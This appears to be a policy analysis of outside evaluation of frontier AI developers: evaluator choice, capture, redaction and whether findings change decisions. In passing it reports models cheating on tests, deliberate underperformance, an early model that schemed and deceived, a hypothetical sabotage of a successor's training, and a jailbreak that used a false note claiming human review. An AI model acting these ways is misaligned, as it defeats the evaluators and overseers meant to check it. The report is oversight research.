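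Developers will probably find it easier to shop around for evaluators in 2027. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. By September, organisations were already competing to become accepted evaluators, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Some officials and executives want alternatives to the existing groups, whose staff they consider too close to the developers. Many businesses already evaluate AI for clients, including the defence contractor Booz Allen. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and leave out important questions, such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities.

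More choice of evaluators could bring in new expertise. It would also create the conditions in which New York's garages were most lenient, where new firms need their first customers and tests leave the tester plenty of discretion.

### Paying in advance and publishing everything

Bolton and colleagues propose three rules for rating agencies. A seller should pay before it sees a proposed rating, so the agency earns the same whatever it finds. Every rating a seller requests should become public, so the seller can't hide bad ones. A regulator should oversee the agencies' methods, because an agency with a guaranteed fee has less reason to work hard.

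The first two rules would be easy to apply to AI. A developer could register each evaluation before it starts, naming the evaluator, the model version and the question. If a report never appeared, everyone would know it was missing. The register would work much like Maricopa County's list of restaurants that refused a grade, and developers could no longer withdraw unnoticed, as METR's pilot allowed. But cautious developers might start fewer evaluations.

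Publication can't stop a developer from interviewing several auditors and hiring the one that seems most lenient. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their proposal, which covers only ratings that a seller has requested.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for evaluators, but it needs a large enough pool of evaluators with the right expertise. If only two organisations can assess scheming, choosing between them at random adds little, and a biologist shouldn't be assigned to test a model's hacking skills. Developers would also object to giving access to their systems to an evaluator whose security they had not checked.

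Kalkar and colleagues suggest a compromise. A fund administrator would choose evaluators based on their expertise, security and plan for the evaluation, and would rotate the work when several qualified. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators as they reached agreed stages, and they wouldn't earn more for finding a problem. The fund would reserve some money for repeat evaluations, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations that promote or carry out evaluations, so they could benefit from such a fund, but their design closely matches the one that worked in Gujarat.

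The money would come from compulsory fees on developers. American drug companies pay fees that support the government's review of their medicines, and public companies fund the board that oversees their auditors. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about decisions to remove posts. Trustees help protect the board's members, but the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust. An AI fund would have the same weakness if Anthropic and OpenAI supplied most of its income and could stop paying.

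Developers and evaluators may both resist giving up their existing relationships with each other. In 2010 the US Senate approved a plan for a board that would assign a credit rating agency to rate each new structured security. The final law replaced the plan with an order to study it. The Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the board, and sellers of these securities still choose their raters.

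### What a licence would add

Lawmakers have shown more interest in licensing evaluators. In these proposals, an independent verification organisation is an expert body that a government has approved to check whether an AI system meets set criteria. The table summarises American laws and bills from Kalkar and colleagues' survey.

| Law or bill | Status | Approval of evaluators | Whether developers must use one |
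|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Voluntary state licence, which the state can revoke | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Pilot with up to five approved organisations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | No licence, but auditors must be competent and financially independent | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Licence through the Commerce Department | Yes, every six months |
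| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State approval based on expertise, independence and methods | No |

A licence can exclude incompetent evaluators and those with obvious conflicts of interest. An evaluator would also have something valuable to lose if the state could revoke the licence. But New York licensed every garage in Bennett and colleagues' study, and the garages still competed for customers by passing cars that should have failed. None of the three enacted laws in the table takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

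Connecticut's pilot could even increase the demand for lenient evaluations. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit, so a pass is worth money even if the evaluation was lenient. That benefit could persuade reluctant developers to take part, but the state would need to check the evaluators' work closely.

Some supporters of licensing consider competition an advantage. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator of their choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government set the required outcomes and withdrew licences from regulators that failed to achieve them. The system could work for frequent failures such as data leaks, which the government could count, but it would work badly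 for catastrophes, which are so rare that a lenient regulator would win most of the customers before one exposed it.

Regular checks of the evaluators' work would make a licence more useful. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that the licensing body re-examine a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that attract credible complaints. An evaluator with serious or repeated faults would get no new work until the body had reviewed its licence. The re-examinations would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, although the reviewers would need access to the same models and documents as the original evaluator.

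### Changing evaluators regularly

Rotating evaluators is another way to make them less dependent on one developer. If METR or Accenture knew it had to leave after three years, it would have less to gain from pleasing its client in the final year. The next evaluator might also find problems the previous one had missed. Since 2016 the EU has generally required banks, insurers and listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, with some extensions. The United States requires only the senior partners on an audit to change, after five years.

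Each time a developer changes evaluators, the new one has to learn how the developer works. This could be a serious problem in AI, where an outside team may have only ten business days with a model and a company's internal tools can change within months. If a developer used two evaluators and replaced one every 18 months, each would stay for three years, and one team would always know the systems well enough to help the other learn them.

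## How developers can control the standards and the findings

A fund that chose and paid evaluators would stop developers from picking lenient ones. But each evaluator would still need a standard to follow, a question to answer, access to the developer's systems and permission to publish its findings. A developer that controls any of these can influence the result no matter who hired the evaluator.

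Capture happens when firms gain control of a standard meant to restrain them, or of its enforcement. The economist George Stigler popularized the idea in 1971, arguing that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI developers can gain this control in four main ways: writing the standard, choosing the scope of an evaluation, controlling what the evaluator publishes, and having social and career ties to its staff.

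Capture is easy to allege, since almost any decision that suits a company can look like proof. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should explain what the public interest required, show that the rule or its enforcement moved away from that and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to cause the change. A company with a seat on a committee or a friend at an evaluator has an opportunity for capture, but showing that the company used that opportunity takes more evidence.

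### OpenAI's playbook for evaluators

In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which advises the organisations that test its models. It recommends that every report explain which claim the test supports and what evidence there is that the result is valid. Much of the advice concerns the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. A weak harness can make a dangerous model look harmless. In one UK AI Security Institute test, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%.

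OpenAI also wants evaluators to check for cheating, refusals, faulty questions, deliberate underperformance and answers the model may have seen in training. As an example of cheating, it cites METR's test of GPT-5.4. The model's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating.

This is good advice, and some of it works against OpenAI's interest in looking safe, because a better harness usually reveals more of a model's dangerous abilities. But OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding product, and suggests the open-source version as a shared setup for comparing coding agents. This could favour OpenAI, because its models may be better adapted to Codex than rival models are. Evaluators could reduce this advantage by testing every model in several setups, which the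 playbook also allows.

The omissions matter more. OpenAI does not cover how outsiders should test for misalignment, and the playbook contains nothing on how long an evaluator needs, who may edit its report or what makes it independent. OpenAI hopes the recommendations will inform national and international standards. If a government adopted them without additions, Alder could easily comply while giving its evaluator only five days with the public version. The evaluator would describe the tasks, the budget and the checks in detail, but Alder's lawyers could still cut any passage they disliked.

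The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, instead set conditions that protect the independence of embedded evaluators. These conditions would do little to exclude an incompetent evaluator. OpenAI's advice on methods might expose one, so a good standard would need both. The Forum's supporters also have interests, since the conditions would probably exclude Accenture, which competes with nonprofit evaluators for work.

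Developers also write guidance together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how members arrange third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when to arrange one.

OpenAI is openly trying to influence a standard, as the evaluators are. None of this is capture yet, but it would be if OpenAI persuaded officials to adopt the playbook in place of rules on access, independence and publication.

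### Companies on Europe's standards committee

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company complies with a legal duty if it follows the matching European standard. Joint Technical Committee 21 drafts the AI standards for two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, so it has a large influence on what counts as compliance. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, and only 9% came from civil society. Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google all had people on the committee.

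A majority of members gives companies an opportunity to weaken a standard, but it doesn't show whether they did. Companies' interests also differ, since a small German software firm may want strict rules for the American models it buys. Companies employ most of the engineers who understand the subject, and few charities can pay someone to attend years of technical meetings.

The committee mostly writes standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. Frontier evaluations come under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that developers got dedicated workshops with the Code's drafters while other participants had fewer chances to speak. The final Code still requires outside evaluators, with exceptions for similar models and for developers that search for an evaluator but fail to find one. These exceptions suit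 developers, but they would also appeal to a drafter worried about a shortage of evaluators.

### How Boeing helped certify its own aircraft

Official inquiries into Boeing had access to internal documents, so they show much more clearly how a company can influence its own safety checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this work at the company, and they were supposed to represent the FAA while doing it. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

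By then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. But the House transportation committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator years earlier, and had considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, and none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

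The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. This comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test because the managers went against an expert judgement about safety after the company asked them to.

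A developer can't cut AI evaluators' pay or pass them over for promotion, as Boeing could with its employees. But the evaluators have no regulator to report to if a developer withholds something, and like the FAA's engineers, they can't ask about a change they have never heard of. Better rules can only partly solve these problems. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and banned interference with their work. Four years later, an expert panel created by the same law found that Boeing managers could still retaliate, for instance through pay.

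### Choosing what the evaluator examines

A developer can decide what an evaluator will miss by choosing what it may examine. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research covers four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from the company's announcement: training did not reward models for subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo could confirm all four without learning whether OpenAI would stop a training run if one of them proved false.

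METR has more freedom at OpenAI, where it can set its own priorities, but only within the company's largest reinforcement learning run. This narrow scope is weak evidence of capture, because that run is a sensible place to start and six people could not examine everything OpenAI does.

Apollo's complaint in December is more serious, because it alleges that OpenAI narrowed the work after agreeing to it. If that is right, OpenAI changed the scope in its own favour, although security concerns or a shortage of staff time could also explain the change. OpenAI's reasons are not public. Each of Apollo's two planned reports will list the questions it could not assess, so readers will at least know about the gap.

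### What each company may remove from a report

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR could publish its conclusions about Claude without a veto from Anthropic. But Anthropic could still require redactions, as EconoTimes noted. The table compares these terms with the ones Apollo negotiated at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
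|---|---|---|
| What the company may have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |
| Protection for unfavourable findings | No company veto over conclusions | No redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may tell readers | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
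| What staff tell the evaluator | Unknown | Publishable only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Both sets of terms let an evaluator publish a damaging conclusion, but neither guarantees that readers will see the evidence for it. OpenAI's promise on unfavourable findings is also hard to enforce, because embarrassing facts are often confidential too. Suppose Apollo found that one training run had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes in 3% of attempts. The figure would embarrass OpenAI, but it would also reveal something about how the company trains its models, so OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove it as confidential. Apollo could still report that training had rewarded concealment and that it could not publish how often.

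The rule on information from staff is more unusual. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks. If the monitor's logs confirm this, Apollo can publish it. Without such logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

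OpenAI has a reasonable argument for a rule like this, because employees can misremember or repeat gossip, and a false claim in an outside report would be hard to correct. But an evaluator could label such a claim as unconfirmed. Asking for an attestation also reveals to OpenAI what Apollo has heard. Since OpenAI approves the list of staff Apollo may talk to, its managers might guess who told Apollo, and an engineer who realised this might not mention the monitor at all.

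### METR's November report with most of the evidence removed

METR's report of 5 November 2026, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, is the best test so far of how redaction affects an evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

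METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same terms, also describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

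Anthropic's reason is believable. Rivals would want to know how the company speeds up its research, and anyone worried about the pace of AI should prefer that they not find out. But the same reason could justify removing almost anything that would help an outsider check METR's answer. Checking matters here because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't tell whether another expert would have chosen METR's.

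METR's report on GPT-5 in August 2025 had far milder redactions. OpenAI removed details of its assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions. But METR had seen much less inside OpenAI than it later saw inside Anthropic. A heavily redacted report can therefore rest on better evidence than a lightly redacted one, though the public has to take more of it on trust.

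METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

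The House of Commons business committee has since tried to see the evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

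The November report shows that Anthropic controlled the evidence but not the verdict. METR published a serious finding, disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing and criticised Anthropic's earlier wording. Anthropic could make the verdict easier to trust without publishing secrets by letting outside reviewers read the removed text, as it promised to do for its risk report on Mythos Preview. For example, the UK AI Security Institute could read the full version of METR's report and tell the committee whether the removed evidence supports the verdict.

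### When an evaluator holds back by itself

An evaluator may also soften a report without any request from the developer. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it resisted redactions in its four-company pilot. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims. METR did not mark these removals because it did not consider the details important enough to its conclusions.

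METR's own account is the clearest evidence that dependence on developers has changed what the public reads. It does not fully meet Carpenter and Moss's test, because there is no sign that the companies demanded METR's restraint. They didn't need to, since METR knew it would want their cooperation again later in the year. Rules against company interference would not prevent this kind of restraint, because only access that a developer can't withdraw would remove the reason for it.

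### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

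A METR spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, so the investigator was not examining a company that her husband already helped to govern. The two could have known that the appointment was possible, but there is no public evidence that they did, or that this influenced the report.

People can be influenced without making a deal. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, admire or meet socially, often without noticing. He called this "cultural capture". An evaluator who has dinner with Anthropic's staff may find their explanations more convincing than a stranger would, but may also hear sooner that something is wrong. Which effect is larger probably varies from person to person, so a marriage or a shared office is evidence only of an opportunity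 for capture.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has also punished unapproved contact with outsiders. It fired three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, and OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

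Outsiders cannot judge this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. Most companies would have dismissed researchers for sharing details that could help someone steal a model. But if these researchers shared evidence of a danger that OpenAI was hiding, their dismissals would strongly suggest that the company was controlling what evaluators could learn.

The news broke less than three weeks after Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and about six weeks before OpenAI named its assessors. Whichever version is true, an employee who now wants to tell Apollo something that isn't in the documents has a good reason to ask a manager or a lawyer first. OpenAI could reduce this fear by promising in writing not to punish staff who honestly answer an approved assessor's questions.

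### Whether METR can check Anthropic

The most hostile case against the current arrangements came four days after Amodei's pledge. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, too small to watch it and too easy to remove.

On closeness, Gyges compares METR with an accounting firm, where having lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally disqualify an auditor. The evidence includes METR's own disclosure about social ties, along with links through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles there. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. (Gyges also objects to METR's free use of models and to some of its donors.)

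Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also expects METR's staff to know that Anthropic can make them leave if they don't "play nice", whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges hesitates to call this capture, because METR was never a regulator and, in Gyges's view, was never independent enough to be captured.

The point about removal is the strongest, and Anthropic has announced nothing that addresses it. The point about size is right if METR is supposed to monitor the whole company, since fifteen interviews reached well under 1% of Anthropic's staff. But METR was investigating one question in the autumn, and two and a half people were enough to discover that Anthropic's public and private reports differed.

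Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials respond to concerns about evaluators' closeness to developers by saying that the field has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is true, and the FAA defended its reliance on Boeing's engineers similarly. Scarce expertise explains why an evaluator might hire from Anthropic, but not why a former Anthropic employee, or someone married to a current one, should lead an assessment of the company when a colleague could do it.

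METR's supporters can also point to its openness, since Gyges learned about the social ties and the shared office from METR itself. Readers who know about a conflict of interest can adjust for it, but people tend to adjust too little. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005 by asking people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose that incentive, perhaps because they felt that the warning made exaggeration fair. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Disclosure may work better for METR, because its readers are more expert than people guessing at coins and its staff have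 professional reputations to protect.

METR's record is better evidence than either side's general arguments. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report in May 2026, and in November it pointed out that Anthropic's public wording was less informative than its private estimate. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do either. But METR has so far criticised Anthropic's reasoning more than its conclusions about catastrophic risk. An honest reviewer of a fairly careful company would do this, and a reviewer friendly to Anthropic might do it too.

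Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. The review would cost little compared with an evaluation. It could establish which METR staff have a spouse or close friend at each developer, or recently worked there, so that METR could assign other people to assess that company.

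## What evaluators expect to achieve and whether findings change decisions

A conflict-of-interest review could make METR more independent, but even a fully independent evaluator reduces risk only if somebody acts on its findings. Each evaluator has a theory of change, an account of how its work should produce the result it wants. The table sets out five such theories, and most evaluators hold more than one.

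| Hoped-for result | Steps | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| A developer makes a model safer | An evaluator finds a danger, and the developer fixes the model or delays it | Accepting a costly fix or a delay |
| Rivals improve | One developer adopts a good practice, and its rivals notice and adopt it too | Copying the depth of the practice as well as its name |
| Governments decide better | An evaluator publishes evidence, officials read and believe it, and they act | Turning evidence into a binding decision |
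| Good practice becomes law | Developers try a practice voluntarily, it works, and lawmakers require it | Keeping the practice strong until lawmakers copy it |
| The world handles a crisis better | An evaluator builds up skill and trust, a crisis comes, and officials take its advice | Winning the trust of the officials in charge |

### Who holds these theories

METR mainly hopes that better information will lead to better decisions. It describes its purpose as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. Its head, Beth Barnes, says it wants to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise, so it keeps trying to work out how dangerous current and near-future systems are. She wants METR to be neutral, even boring, and to explain rather than persuade.

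Barnes gives examples of how this could help. METR could find problems in a company's safeguards that its own staff had missed. METR could also make companies more likely to disclose early incidents, and help the public understand those incidents. If politicians later become much more willing to act, METR could help them choose a sensible response. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) gives a similar aim for its research, which is to inform how companies manage risk and how governments track it.

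Apollo Research puts more weight on what happens inside companies. It wants evaluators there early because a misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successor long before any launch. It also tries to influence governments. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified in the US Senate, and Apollo has suggested that EU guidelines and US government purchasing rules adopt the kinds of access it recommends.

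The hope that rivals will copy good practice is strongest around Anthropic, which in September 2023 became the first company to publish a policy linking dangerous abilities to safeguards. Anthropic later rewrote this Responsible Scaling Policy and began publishing regular risk reports. GovAI hoped that other companies would publish such reports too, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the same revision, explains that voluntary practice was supposed to shape the law by giving politicians a baseline to build on if they came to want strong rules. If they didn't, companies' existing practices might be the best protection available.

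### The charge that conditional commitments were a waste

The early safety policies relied on developers' promises to slow down or stop if a model reached a certain level of danger, until they had adequate safeguards. Evaluators would work out how to tell when a model had reached that level. Anthropic's revised policy weakened this arrangement. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change is that the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company has already released one.

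Some people in AI safety concluded that years of work had been wasted. One critic, who had wanted campaigners to push for a direct slowdown in 2023, estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into plans built on conditional commitments. The critic argued that evaluators never produced tests clear enough to trigger a commitment, and that no company or country accepted a binding one. The critic thought campaigners should have explained the danger to politicians and asked for rules that took effect at once, such as legal liability for harm or limits on new data centres.

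Defenders replied that evaluations came before conditional commitments and are useful without them. They also thought politicians had shown even less interest in an immediate pause. One argued that a pause in 2023 would have deprived researchers of valuable time with better models while preventing almost no catastrophic risk. Another said METR and Apollo had moved away from the conditional plan at least a year earlier. Barnes disputed that METR had drawn many experienced technical researchers away from other safety work, though another participant recognised about half its staff from earlier years in the field.

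The critic is right that the most ambitious version of the plan, in which a test result would automatically stop a developer, hasn't happened. The criticism is weaker against METR's other aims, since evidence about AI research at Anthropic can inform a government whether or not Anthropic has promised to pause. The 60% figure is one person's impression, and nobody can now test how politicians would have responded to a different campaign in 2023.

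### What developers did about 179 serious findings

In November 2026 *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined whether companies and governments act on what outside evaluators find. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

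The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse. An adverse finding had to come from actual evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. The last condition makes the sample more convincing, because a developer can't easily dismiss a danger covered by the industry's own policies. The researchers had also set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the adverse findings met them.

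The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company described it publicly and explicitly connected it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

### Why a missing response doesn't prove inaction

A developer can fix a problem without crediting the evaluator who found it. Moonshot, for example, removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro after two governments had tested its previous model, but didn't mention their test. Under the Belfer Center's definition, this would count as no response even if the test was the only reason for the change.

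The public record doesn't show whether the industry is fairly responsive or ignores most warnings, because developers may act on a finding without crediting the evaluator. If developers acted on 100 of the 179 findings but credited the evaluator only a quarter of the time, the researchers would find 25 responses. They would also find 25 if developers acted on only 25 findings and credited the evaluator every time.

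Developers have some good reasons not to say how they responded to a finding. Describing a new filter in detail can help an attacker get around it. The developer may also have already known about the problem and started to fix it, and some findings concern old models that the developer was about to replace.

The sample could miss successes too. If an evaluator privately reports a flaw and the developer fixes it before launch, the flaw may never appear in a published report. The sample would also miss bad findings that developers kept out of print, so the gaps could make developers look better or worse than they are. The study period also ended before the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI had produced much.

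The Belfer Center concludes only that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding to findings in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. That is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on outside evaluation, because a customer or official who reads about a dangerous flaw usually can't find out whether the developer has fixed it.

The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. In the United States, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't order changes. However, the Transportation Department must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation it receives from the board. AI developers could accept a similar duty without giving evaluators any power over a launch.

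### Fixes that developers have documented

Some developers have described what they changed after an outside test. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found ways around the filters that block questions about weapons. One attack added a false note saying that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic fixed that weakness. Another disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

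OpenAI gave a similar account the same month. The UK institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Some reports led OpenAI to change its software, and others led it to retrain its filters. These cases are good evidence for the theory that findings make models safer, because the developers themselves say the outside tests prompted the changes. OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent within one business day is another such case.

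Evaluators have also changed what developers write, though a developer can accept many of an evaluator's comments and leave the main disagreement unresolved. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, then a revision it received on 3 March, and expected the public version to change accordingly. METR also updated its review of the February risk report to account for changes Anthropic was expected to make, but *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

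Apollo came closer to influencing a launch in 2025. It tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and released a later version in May. But Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and attributed it to a fault it later fixed, so it would probably have held back the early version even without Apollo's advice.

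No developer seems to have publicly credited an outside evaluator with delaying the launch of a frontier model. The documented fixes are mostly to specific flaws that developers could repair at little commercial cost. Developers have made more expensive decisions after actual incidents. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the misbehaviour of summer 2026. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in may have contributed, but the break-in itself gave OpenAI plenty of reason to slow down.

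### METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up

The most important recent case is METR's 5 November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast in the later period. Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

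The estimate is quite uncertain. Brinsa reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, based partly on non-public evidence.

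Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Progress depends on computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for the pace of progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. She calls the figure very uncertain, and it relies on a simple economic model. Cotra works for METR but did not take part in the assessment.

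### Whether METR changed Anthropic's mind

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The documents for Anthropic's share sale record how its position changed, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions.

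| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of Anthropic's August risk report |
| 9 November | Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
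| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expects from future models |

In its review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models could plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that METR changed Anthropic's mind, but doesn't prove it.

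Some evidence supports this. Anthropic had to read METR's work before publication to decide what to redact, so METR's conclusions could have influenced even the wording of 2 November. METR's staff had also been asking Anthropic's researchers about acceleration since August. Once outsiders had reported that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold months earlier, it would have been awkward for Anthropic to stay silent.

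Three days before METR published, Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Both organisations were studying the same internal data and could have reached similar conclusions separately. METR measured an acceleration that had already happened, while Anthropic relied on its expectations. Anthropic also had a legal motive to disclose this, because a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides something important from investors.

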